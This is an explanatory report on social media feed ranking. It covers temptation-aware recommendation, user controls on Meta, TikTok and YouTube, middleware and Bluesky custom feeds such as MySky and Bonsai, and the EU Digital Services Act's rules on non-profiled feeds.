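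It gave people the most enrichment in every scenario, including when it had to estimate the unknowns from past behavior. This was still true when the researchers distributed enrichment and temptation less evenly across items, so that a few were extreme.

When the platform's items were more enriching than the outside options, ranking by clicks or temptation beat ranking by ratings or enrichment, because tempting recommendations were better at keeping people from leaving for something worse. This supports engagement ranking, but only where people's alternatives are poor. When the outside options were more enriching, ranking by clicks or ratings tended to draw people away from them.

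The simulated people followed the model exactly, so these results show only that the method works if the model is right.

The researchers also used MovieLens, a film-rating website. The dataset has 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users but doesn't record which recommendations people saw or clicked on, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They sampled people and films, and treated 25 of each person's ratings as viewing choices. If a rated film was outside the sample, they counted it as an outside option. They worked out what a ratings-based recommender would have suggested at each point, and assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment (f = 1).

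From this they estimated how tempting each film was to each person, treated the estimates as the truth and simulated another 50 rounds. The new algorithm again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. Nobody chose or watched a film in this test, though. People can rate a film they saw years ago, so the order in which they rate films is poor evidence of what tempted them on a given evening. The outside option was also always another film, rather than something like sleeping or studying for an exam.

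### Why a firm might not recommend leaving

In the example with a good outside option, the cat video keeps 92% of people on the platform and the documentary keeps 11%. A company that earns its money from advertising has an obvious reason to prefer the cat video. A subscription company loses less when someone goes to bed, because the fee stays the same, but it may worry that people who watch less will cancel. Anwar and colleagues cite Reed Hastings of Netflix, who counted sleep among the company's competitors.

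Companies do have some reasons to let users log off. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as running down with long use, so a well-timed break can increase long-term engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that people may also quit altogether if impulse takes over too much of their time. But both reasons apply only when the company gains from the person's absence. They don't apply to a student who would be better off studying every evening for a month but would keep using the app anyway.

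Anwar and colleagues say their system imposes no moral standard on users because it serves what users themselves want, and they suggest letting people choose between it and an engagement-based feed. That choice matters because the algorithm can get people to leave by recommending something they will probably refuse. For example, it might show a student a dull documentary so that the student leaves to study. A message such as "You planned to stop at nine" would be more direct and more honest, and the student could disagree with it.

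The model also gives the platform a new number to manipulate. In the example, keeping the person is right if the outside option is worth less than about 5.3, and the platform itself estimates what that option is worth. It could get a low estimate by surveying people about their time off the platform on dull afternoons and applying the answers to bedtime. It would be safer to ask a random sample of people the next day what they did after leaving and how glad they were of it, and to average the answers separately for each time of day. If someone has already said they want to be asleep by eleven, the platform should use that instead of its own estimate.

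## Telling the platform's algorithm what to show

A platform could avoid much of its guesswork by letting people say what they want and acting on it. Large platforms have long had buttons for this, such as "Not interested", and some let people choose from a list of topics. Since late 2025, Meta has also let people type a description of what they want, which a language model matches to posts.

### Buttons, topic lists and written requests

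Buttons are quick to use but vague. When someone taps "Show less" on Facebook, the software temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. The tap is the same whether the person dislikes the topic, dislikes the author, or has seen the same joke four times that week. Other controls are more specific. Meta's *User Control* describes one that hides posts containing chosen words, so a vegetarian can block "steak", and another that stops suggested posts for 30 days.

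TikTok's Manage Topics, introduced in 2024, has sliders for broad categories such as sports, dance and current affairs. In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that also catch related words, so blocking "remodeling" blocks "renovation" too, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). The sliders are easy to understand, but sports has only one, so someone can't use it to get match reports without transfer gossip.

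Written requests can be much more specific. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained what made them possible in a June 2026 essay that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Ranking software has long stored each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together, but people couldn't read the coordinates. A language model can give a cluster of posts a name, such as "men's fashion". The platform can then show people what it has inferred about them, and they can reply in the same terms. Language models now analyze every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels for qualities ranging from topic to tone, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), so a request for "less stressful news" is at least feasible.

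| Tool | Introduced | What the person does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's Manage Topics | 2024 | Moves sliders and blocks keywords | No stated limit |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | December 2025 for Reels, June 2026 for the main feed | Edits a list of inferred interests or types new ones | No stated limit |
| Threads' Dear Algo | February 2026 | Writes a public post | Three days |
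| Threads' Your Algo | June 2026 | Makes a private request | One, three or seven days |
| Facebook's written requests | October 2026 | Writes to a chatbot and answers follow-up questions | No stated limit |

Instagram infers a list of each user's interests, and one change to that list applies to the main feed, Reels and the Explore page. Posts that appear because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Showing people the list is useful in itself, because they can remove interests they never meant to declare, such as celebrity gossip.

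On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can ask to see more or less of something by writing "Dear Algo" and their request in a public post. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A private version followed four months later, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, explained in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that Threads rejects some requests, mainly because they ask for material it doesn't allow or recommend, or because it has too few suitable posts.

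Facebook's newest tool makes feedback buttons less vague. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that the tool may ask people what they disliked after they tap "Not interested". YouTube has buttons for rejecting a video or a whole channel. When Threads launched Your Algo, X had no equivalent, according to The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users*.

### A considered request or a passing mood

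A typed request seems like good evidence of reflective interest, since the person has to decide what they want and put it into words, but it may express only what they want at that moment. Someone who types "more funny clips" at eleven on Monday night has made a clear and deliberate request, and may still regret the result on Tuesday. Meta presents these tools mostly as a way to meet such momentary wants. Its examples for Dear Algo are seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a TV show the person hasn't caught up on. On Facebook, recommendations adapt within the same session to "what matters to you right now", according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026).

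People may ask for tempting content less often than they give in to it. The Chinese app users interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* used explicit feedback mainly to reduce inappropriate content and make recommendations more relevant. People are more likely to stand by corrections like these the next day.

The time limit on Threads suits the basketball game and the TV show, but someone learning Spanish would have to repeat their request about 122 times a year if each one lasts three days, or 52 times if each lasts seven. The limit is worse for someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants fewer posts about dieting, because they would have to keep bringing up the subject they are trying to avoid.

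Hayes said the three-day limit on Dear Algo might change. He added that if people engage with a lot of the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. Whether a request outlasts the limit then depends on how much the person engages with those posts. A request for gossip will probably get enough clicks to last, while a request for long articles may lapse even if the person reads one a week and is glad of it.

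Expiry does suit temporary goals such as the trip to Lisbon, because nobody has to remember to cancel the request. A better design would let people pick any end date or none. When a request ran out, the platform could show a few of the posts it had led to and ask whether to renew it. A renewal would be better evidence of what the person wants than the original request, because they would have seen what the request led to.

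Early in 2026, Instagram invited people to "build your 2026 algorithm" by highlighting three topics for the year, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Choosing topics for a whole year takes people further from the temptations of the moment, but it also encourages the kind of answers people give when making New Year's resolutions.

### How few people use the controls

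Staff who spoke to Cunningham and colleagues said that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts. One company increased use tenfold by adding prompts and making the buttons more visible. The same increase on a platform that started at 2% would bring use to only 20%.

Many people don't know the controls exist. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick found that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2024). According to internal Meta documents from 2022, quoted in a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to adjust their notifications.

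The same lawsuit quotes a 2021 Meta document about a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on when it was off by default, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on and 65% turned it off. This setting doesn't affect ranking, but the figures show how much a default can matter. If the two groups were alike and everyone who changed the setting meant to, then 0.72% wanted the counts hidden, 65% wanted to see them, and the remaining 34% would have kept either default.

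Neither default shows what that 34% would want if they thought about it, so a platform can't treat the lack of a request as approval of the feed. It also can't assume that people will passively keep a default they dislike, since nearly two-thirds of this group changed one.

Written requests might attract more people, because a person can describe an interest that no fixed menu includes. Some workshop participants hoped for this in 2024, but others doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write full sentences. Meta hasn't published the share of users who write requests. On its July 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Susan Li said that Shape Your Feed, a control on Facebook, had shown "over 80% retention" among people who engaged with it. She didn't say whether they returned to the tool or to Facebook, or over what period. If she meant Facebook, judging the tool's effect would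 require a comparison with similar people who didn't use it, since people who open feed settings are probably regular users already.

### Whether the controls work

In 2022 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of YouTube's feedback buttons. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommendations. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

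| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. That is reasonable for someone who rejects one bad cooking video but still likes cooking. But it also means that someone who wants to stop seeing a topic has no reliable button for saying so.

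Liu, Wu and Resnick found "Not interested" much more effective. They set up automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one control to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. The controls had little effect on the recommendations shown next to a video.

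The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 11% and 88% isn't evidence that YouTube improved its button. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and had no urge to go back to the topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual, perhaps watching more of what they had rejected. If that explains part of the gap, the button works best for people who have the self-control to avoid those videos without it.

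Both studies predate written requests. In November 2026 Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. He identified nine common types and wrote that there was still little understanding of how they alter people's feeds, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Researchers could audit written requests by giving the same one to two sets of automated accounts and having only one set keep clicking on the unwanted topic. The difference between their feeds would show how much clicking weakens the request.

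A control that works may still leave people less satisfied. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, found that giving people a choice of algorithm raised their expectations and led them to examine posts more critically. The people Popowski and colleagues interviewed about their ideal feeds also seemed to become harder to please. Satisfaction scores alone could therefore make a useful control look like a failure, so an audit should also check whether people got what they asked for.

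### When clicks outweigh a request

Clicks can override a request because both usually feed into the same ranking score. Meta hasn't disclosed how it weighs Dear Algo requests against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, but a simplified version shows the problem. In the earlier example, a funny clip scored 0.25 on predicted engagement and a post about housing policy scored 0.20. If the person asks for more about housing and the request adds 0.10 to every housing post, the housing post scores 0.30 and ranks first.

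Over the next two days, the person watches the clips that still appear and skips half the housing posts. The software updates its predictions, and now a typical clip scores 0.34 and a typical housing post 0.16. The bonus raises the housing post to only 0.26, so the clips rank above it again even though the request is still active.

Platforms can use passive viewing even to predict deliberate feedback. Facebook's ranking system predicts how likely someone is to tap "Show more" on a post. Its inputs include the person's taps over the past 180 days and how often they watched a video for at least 30 seconds in the last month. The system description doesn't give the weight of either input.

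What people click on is sometimes a better guide than what they ask for. Someone who asks for opera and skips every aria may have liked the idea of opera more than the music, and a feed that kept offering it would be tiresome. Skipping is therefore reasonable evidence against a request for more of something. But clicking is poor evidence against a request for less, because people ask for less gossip when they worry about how often they click on it, and another click doesn't show that they've changed their minds.

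A platform could respect this difference by letting skips gradually weaken a request for more of a topic, while ignoring clicks when someone has asked for less of it. It could also reserve a share of the feed, such as two posts in every ten, for requested topics, and keep that share even if its predictions for clips rose. If someone's behavior conflicted with their request for several weeks, the platform could ask whether they still wanted what they had requested. That would be less annoying than asking after every click and would leave the decision with them.

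### Control as a way to raise engagement

Mosseri's essay presents Your Algorithm as a way to restore influence that people lost over their main feed. As recommended posts from strangers filled the feed, choosing whom to follow no longer gave people much influence over what they saw. He thinks this is part of why people feel uneasy about social media. He also writes that giving people this influence is in Instagram's business interest.

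Li was more specific about that interest on Meta's earnings call. She named providing engaging experiences as the first of two main drivers of revenue, and discussed the new controls under that heading. A control can raise engagement and help people at the same time, for example by replacing dull posts with ones they asked for. But a company that judges the control only by engagement will keep the versions that lengthen sessions and drop any that help people leave. Product teams have reason to do this, because companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

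What a control lets people request is a clue to its purpose. Instagram users can ask for more running or fewer recipes but not for fewer ads, as Engadget noted. Meta offers daily time reminders and a sleep mode, but as separate settings. A person can't use a topic list to ask for a feed that is easy to put down after ten at night.

Requests may also be valuable to advertisers, who would pay to know that someone has asked for posts about fertility treatment or debt. Meta already uses people's interactions with its AI assistant to personalize ads, and PPC Land noted that the company hadn't said whether it would also use Dear Algo requests to target ads. People who suspect that it will may hold back the requests that matter most to them.

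Creators can also exploit the tools. Because anyone can repost a Dear Algo request, a creator could ask fans to repost one for their favorite subject and change thousands of feeds for three days. Private requests prevent this, but creators can still add popular topics to their captions or misspell a word that many people have blocked. Software that examines the video itself would catch more of these tricks than software that reads only the caption.

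The most direct check on the platform is whether it follows requests that reduce viewing time. With users' consent, it could withhold the effect of a "less of this" request from a small random group, then compare how much of the unwanted topic they and others who made the request saw. It should publish that difference alongside the change in time spent. If people who ask for fewer clips get fewer clips and spend less time in the app, the control works, even though it would fail a launch test based on engagement.

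## Choosing or composing one's own feed algorithm

When people ask a platform for fewer clips, the platform still decides how much the request counts. People would have more say if they could replace the algorithm with one that someone else built or one they compose themselves.

### One decision for the whole week

A feed algorithm that someone chooses on Sunday ranks hundreds of posts over the following week. If they calmly pick one that leaves out clips, they don't have to turn down 120 clips one at a time on Monday evening. Economists call this a commitment device, because people use it to limit what they can easily do later.

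Whether the commitment holds depends on how hard it is to undo. In the earlier example of present bias, the clips are worth 6 to the person on Monday evening and the documentary 5. The person will switch to the clips if that takes one tap, but will stick with Sunday's choice if the nuisance of switching outweighs the difference of 1.

A feed that is easy to leave might still help a little, because people have to think of a clip before they can look for it. But one X user interviewed for *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) tries to stay in the feed of followed accounts and often drifts to the For You page, which the user called "a time drain".

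Bluesky is a social network where anyone can publish a feed algorithm. According to its *Algorithmic choice*, the company wanted people to reach outside feeds "as effortlessly as their home timeline". New feeds need this to compete, but it also keeps the default feed one tap away for people who have chosen another. Users can make returning to the default less easy by setting another feed as their main one and removing Discover, Bluesky's own algorithmic feed (Suder, 2024, *A complete guide to Bluesky 🦋*).

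A platform could also offer an optional delay, so that a switch made at eleven at night takes effect the next morning. The delay would give someone giving in to temptation time to change their mind, and would keep someone leaving a bad feed there for only one more evening. Turning the delay off would also have to take a day, or people would turn it off when tempted. The drawback is that someone who wanted the clips after a hard Monday couldn't get them that evening.

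### The middleware proposal

The case for letting outsiders write feed algorithms began with worries about political power rather than users' impulses. In 2020 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* proposed "middleware", third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who led the group, said that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what information to amplify or suppress, according to Stanford HAI. He told ProMarket (2020) that he preferred middleware to antitrust remedies.

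The group left open who would pay for middleware and how governments should encourage it. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) returned to these questions in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*. They imagine people switching between several news feeds on Facebook, or filtering Amazon's search results to favor sustainable products made in their own country. This can't happen unless the platforms give outside services access. Most haven't, and X has become less open.

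Letting outside companies rank feeds raises a serious privacy objection on a platform like Facebook, because their software has to read each user's feed, including posts that friends shared with only a few people. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* that each new company with access to users' data adds a security risk. The problem is smaller on Bluesky, where posts and likes are already public. Elsewhere, the outside company could give its ranking rules to the platform to run, so that no posts leave the platform's servers. Users would then have to trust the platform to run the rules honestly.

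It's also unclear who would pay for middleware, although some of it is cheap. Willison (2026) describes an independent Bluesky feed, also called For You, that one developer runs from a living-room server for $30 a month. The developer estimates that this system could handle all of Bluesky's roughly 1 million daily users if it used the cheapest algorithm that works. But software that analyzes every post in real time costs thousands of dollars a month, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, and a hobbyist probably couldn't afford that.

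Some people will use middleware to build echo chambers. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool that builds feeds from written descriptions, quotes a user who asked for trustworthy, neutral sources but ruled out conservative outlets. Another user was happy to get articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, so the tool can also widen what people read.

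Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, replied to critics who argued that middleware wouldn't reduce toxic content and might increase it. Middleware was meant to reduce the platforms' power over political speech, and it could do that while leaving some people with worse political feeds. Any feed built on reflective interest has the same problem, because a person can decide calmly that they never want to hear from the other side.

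The effort required of users may limit middleware more than any of these problems, since few people use even the ranking controls they already have. But picking a ready-made feed takes much less work than designing one, and an organization people already trust, such as a newspaper or a union, could maintain the feed.

### How Bluesky's custom feeds work

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues call them the first large-scale example of middleware for recommending posts. A feed works in four steps:

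1. Bluesky sends out public posts in a continuous stream that anyone can read, known as the firehose.
2. The feed maker's server reads the stream and stores the posts that fit the feed's rule.
3. The server sorts those posts, for example by time, by popularity or by a prediction of what each reader will like.
4. When someone opens the feed in the Bluesky app, the app asks the server for posts and shows them in the order it receives them.

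Readers don't need to open a separate program to use a custom feed. This matters because it is hard to keep people using an outside tool, as noted in *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed for academic papers.

Most feeds follow simple rules. Their makers generally use free tools such as SkyFeed or Graze to match keywords, so a gardening feed that looks for "garden" might also include posts about Madison Square Garden. Some of the feed makers Zhou and colleagues interviewed said they didn't really understand the matching rules they had written and avoided changing them.

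Zhou and colleagues also analyzed 88,302 custom feeds, using data they began collecting in January 2026. Outsiders can't see who has opened or pinned a feed, so the researchers counted its likes. They found that 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts.

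These figures understate use, since many people read without liking anything. They also make some successful feeds look like failures. Many feed makers began by building feeds for themselves, and a feed that serves one person well is successful even if nobody else finds it.

### MySky's sliders

Renée DiResta, a co-editor of the 2024 middleware report, and Jonathan Stray, a contributor to it, have since built a custom feed called MySky. Its users can adjust each stage of the ranking (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *🎛️📲 Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

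| Stage | What the user can change | Settings in the essay's screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look, and how much to draw from followed accounts, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts | 7 days; 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% |
| Ranking | Weights for "engaging" and "constructive", and a slider for politics | 0.5 and 0.5; 1.0 |
| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | Not shown |

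Raising the share of one source lowers the shares of the others, so people have to give something up, as with the ten coins in the study by Kim and colleagues.

In the ranking stage, "engaging" is the predicted chance that this user will like, share or comment on a post. "Constructive" measures whether the post shows qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. It can include anger and strong disagreement if they help people relate to each other across a difference, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026). Leaving out politics, a simplified version of the score is:

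Score = engaging weight × engaging + constructive weight × constructive

Suppose a funny clip rates 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, while a post about housing policy rates 0.5 and 0.7. With both weights at 0.5, the clip scores 0.50 and the housing post 0.60. If the user lowers the constructive weight below 0.3 and leaves the other alone, the clip moves ahead. The diversification stage can change the order again, for instance by pushing down the fifth housing post in a row.

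A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position, which users can draw on to adjust their feeds. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) points out that people struggle to work out how to change an algorithm that learns only from behavior.

Neither slider measures reflective interest, however. A high "engaging" score can come from a quick, angry reply, and a post can be constructive even if its subject bores the user. MySky's design allows more scores, so developers could add a slider for the predicted chance that the user will be glad to have seen a post. They would need survey answers to train the model that makes this prediction.

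*GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. That is about 6% of Bluesky's daily users if the total Willison gave in April still holds, so a fair number of people are willing to use an outside feed. But the figure includes people who never adjust the sliders and have therefore only exchanged Bluesky's defaults for Stray and DiResta's.

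### From a written intention to a feed

Bonsai, which researchers at Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL built for Bluesky, starts with a description in the user's own words. The software then works in four stages:

1. Planning: a language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with a list of things to include or limit. The user edits both.
2. Sourcing: the software collects up to 100 posts from each source over the past 96 hours, then looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
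3. Curating: a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences, and the software removes any post that gets 0.
4. Ranking: the software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, with weights that depend on which of four presets the user picked.

The ranking stage uses a weighted Borda count, a voting method that gives items points for their place in each of several lists. Suppose there are three posts, and first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. An essay comes first for relevance, last for recency and second for popularity. A joke comes last for relevance and first for the other two. If relevance has a weight of 0.6 and recency and popularity have 0.2 each, the essay gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points and the joke gets 0.8. With equal weights, the essay gets 1 and the joke 1.33. A user who writes a careful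 description can therefore still get a feed led by popular posts if they pick the wrong preset.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered several subjects, such as one combining quantum computing, machine learning and European politics. The other 16 each covered one interest, such as college basketball or making video games. Fifteen feeds had instructions to filter something out. One user wanted no mention of the United States, and another wanted no sad, rude or controversial posts.

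Annotators rated 70% of sampled posts from the feeds as relevant to the user's request, and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

Some participants also felt freer to like and reply to posts because they knew it wouldn't fill their feed with similar posts. On an ordinary feed, a like serves as both a message to a friend and an instruction to the algorithm. Wiggins (2026), in *A Bluesky feed for one*, trained a feed on his own past likes and found that many of them had been social gestures.

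People most disliked the work involved. Four participants put a lot of effort into refining their feeds and thought it was worth it, while five made small edits and stopped. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. Several wanted to know which source a post had come from, because otherwise they couldn't tell which setting to fix. Others struggled to put a preference into words. One participant found describing their sense of humor "pretty hard to do".

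One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt guilty putting this in writing when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out. That guilt might have kept the participant from making a request that would have helped them. In such cases, people may answer more honestly with a private "less of this" button than in a text box.

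In 2026 Bluesky began testing Attie, its own tool for building feeds from typed requests. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reported that Bluesky users responded coolly.

### Choosing values instead of topics

Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed according to values such as wisdom, honesty or cheerfulness. Kolluri and colleagues collected 145 values from six published lists, dropped the ones that software couldn't judge from a single post and merged those that overlapped, which left 78. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses a value, from 0 for not at all to 2 for strongly. Users give each value they care about a positive or negative weight of up to 1, and the extension adds up the results:

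Score = sum over values of (rating × weight)

The extension can only reorder posts that X has already chosen, about 70 at a time, and X chooses them largely to get a reaction. Someone who asks for wisdom sees the wisest of those posts first.

In one study, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library. Those 44 set weights for about half of its values on average. Nearly three-quarters raised "Knowledge, informativeness" and more than half raised "Wisdom", choices that seem to reflect who they would like to be. But "Cheerful" had a higher average weight than "Wisdom" (0.47 versus 0.33), so they didn't only want edifying posts.

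Kolluri and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who tried both a single list of values and the full library, and ten preferred the library. This shows that people like having more options for controlling their feeds, but not that the resulting feeds were better for them.

### Wanting control and benefiting from it

Neither the Bonsai study nor the Alexandria studies compared people who controlled their feeds with similar people who kept their usual ones. They also didn't ask participants weeks later whether they were glad of what they had read. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether people would eventually go back to engagement ranking. El Malki and colleagues worry about "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while its main feed stays the same.

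Larger experiments have measured outcomes, but researchers assigned the feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a six-month test with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension gave some of them one of five alternative rankings, including one that raised posts likely to bridge political divides and lowered toxic ones. Across all five, an index of hostility between supporters of opposing parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Users' ratings of their experience on the platforms fell by about the same amount (0.038), and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

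MySky's "constructive" slider builds on this work. The results suggest that raising it could be slightly good for politics and slightly unpleasant for the reader. Someone could reasonably choose that trade, but it is a different aim from reflective interest.

Researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on Bluesky to one of three custom-built algorithms for two months around the 2024 election. They found that redesigned feeds could reduce toxic content and make the network more enjoyable, according to Northwestern IPR.

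People who choose their own feeds might do better than this, because they know what they want, or worse, because they overestimate their appetite for serious posts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti et al., 2026) describes how independent researchers can run experiments without a platform's help by changing feeds on a live network such as Bluesky. One useful experiment on this question would give half the participants the feed they had designed and give the other half a feed designed by someone with similar interests. If both groups were equally glad to have read what they did, the benefit would come from having a well-made feed, and people could leave the designing to others.

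### How feed makers, creators and users can game the choice

Someone who subscribes to a feed called "Calm Science" relies on its name and description, but the feed maker can change the rule behind it at any time, and has a reason to if the change would make the feed more popular. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* invites people to "Grow your audience. Keep the revenue." In its own tests, Graze found two to six times as many likes, reposts and replies when it personalized feeds. A feed maker who tries to match those gains will end up ranking by engagement, which many subscribers chose the feed to avoid.

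So far most feed makers are unpaid hobbyists, and many of those Zhou and colleagues interviewed judge their feeds by whether people find each other and feel welcome. The temptation to change a feed's rule will be strongest for makers of the few feeds with big audiences, where a change affects the most people. Bluesky could reduce it by telling subscribers when a feed's rule changes and letting them keep the old version. Public code also helps outsiders notice changes. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) presents MySky's code as something anyone can study or copy.

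Creators can get into a keyword feed by adding the right hashtag, and some feed makers already spend time removing spam and self-promotion. Getting into a feed that uses a language model to select posts takes more skill. For example, someone could try to pass off an insult as constructive by opening with "I'm genuinely curious why" and adding a personal story.

Alexandria's formula adds up every value a post expresses, so a post that weakly expresses many values can outscore one that strongly expresses a single value. If a user gives four values a weight of 0.5 each, a post that strongly expresses one of them scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, while a post that weakly expresses all four scores 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2. A writer could exploit this by mentioning kindness, wisdom, beauty and friendship in one bland paragraph. Counting only the one or two values a post expresses most strongly would reduce the benefit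 of doing this.

Users can fool themselves by building a feed they think they should read and then reading another. A person might pin feeds for Spanish and science, enjoy having them there and spend every evening in the default feed. The hours spent in each feed don't show on their own whether people want the feeds they choose, because people leave those feeds for different reasons. One Bonsai user went back to the feed of followed accounts because the posts they engaged with most came from people they already followed, which is a good reason to leave. The X user who drifts over to the For You page calls it a time drain, so the hours spent there are weak evidence of a preference for it.

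The platform could tell these cases apart by asking people who keep switching from their chosen feed to another whether they want to change the chosen feed, delete it or make the other one harder to reach. It should ask in the morning, when the other feed is less tempting.

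## Feeds that do not use personal profiles

People who don't want to choose a third-party algorithm or build their own can ask for a simpler, non-profiled feed, which orders posts without using a profile of the individual user, for example by time. The EU requires the largest platforms to offer one. Someone who keeps losing Monday evenings to clips might choose it because it doesn't select clips based on what the platform has inferred about them.

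### What the feed loses and what it keeps

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, describes a profiled feed as one ranked by a system that learns from what a person likes, interacts with or spends time on (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Without that learning, a platform still has a lot of other information it can use to rank a feed.

| Ingredient | Can a non-profiled feed use it? |
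|---|---|
| Accounts the person follows | Yes, as an instruction from the person |
| Time of posting | Yes |
| Total likes or views from all users | Yes, since the total is the same for everyone |
| A post's quality score or average survey answer | Yes, since neither depends on who is looking |
| Predictions of what this person will click or watch | No |
| Interests inferred from this person's saves, ratings or answers | No |

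A feed that does not use personal profiles can still rank by engagement. A list of the day's most-watched clips, for example, uses no profile, but it puts whatever tempted the most people at the top of everyone's screen.

### What the law says

The rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), has three paragraphs:

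1. Platforms that use recommender systems must set out the "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change or influence them.
2. Those parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user. They must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
3. Where users have several options for how a recommender orders information, the platform must let them select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ordering happens.

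Article 38 also applies to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates when they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A company with a chronological main feed must therefore still offer an option without profiling for its short-video feed.

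Neither article requires the non-profiled feed to be the default or sets how long a user's choice must last. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the Commission issue guidelines on practices such as repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

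In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in an Amsterdam court, raising the question of how long a user's choice of feed must last. Facebook and Instagram both had a non-profiled feed, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid it behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the apps also went back to the profiled feed after a user closed them.

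On October 2, 2025, the court found that Meta had broken the DSA. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users have to actively select a non-profiled feed, so it isn't plausible that they mean to cancel that choice just by moving to another part of the app. The court also reasoned that making them choose again every time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

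The reset also took away the benefit of deciding in advance. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the non-profiled feed 70 times a week, each time with the profiled feed already on the screen.

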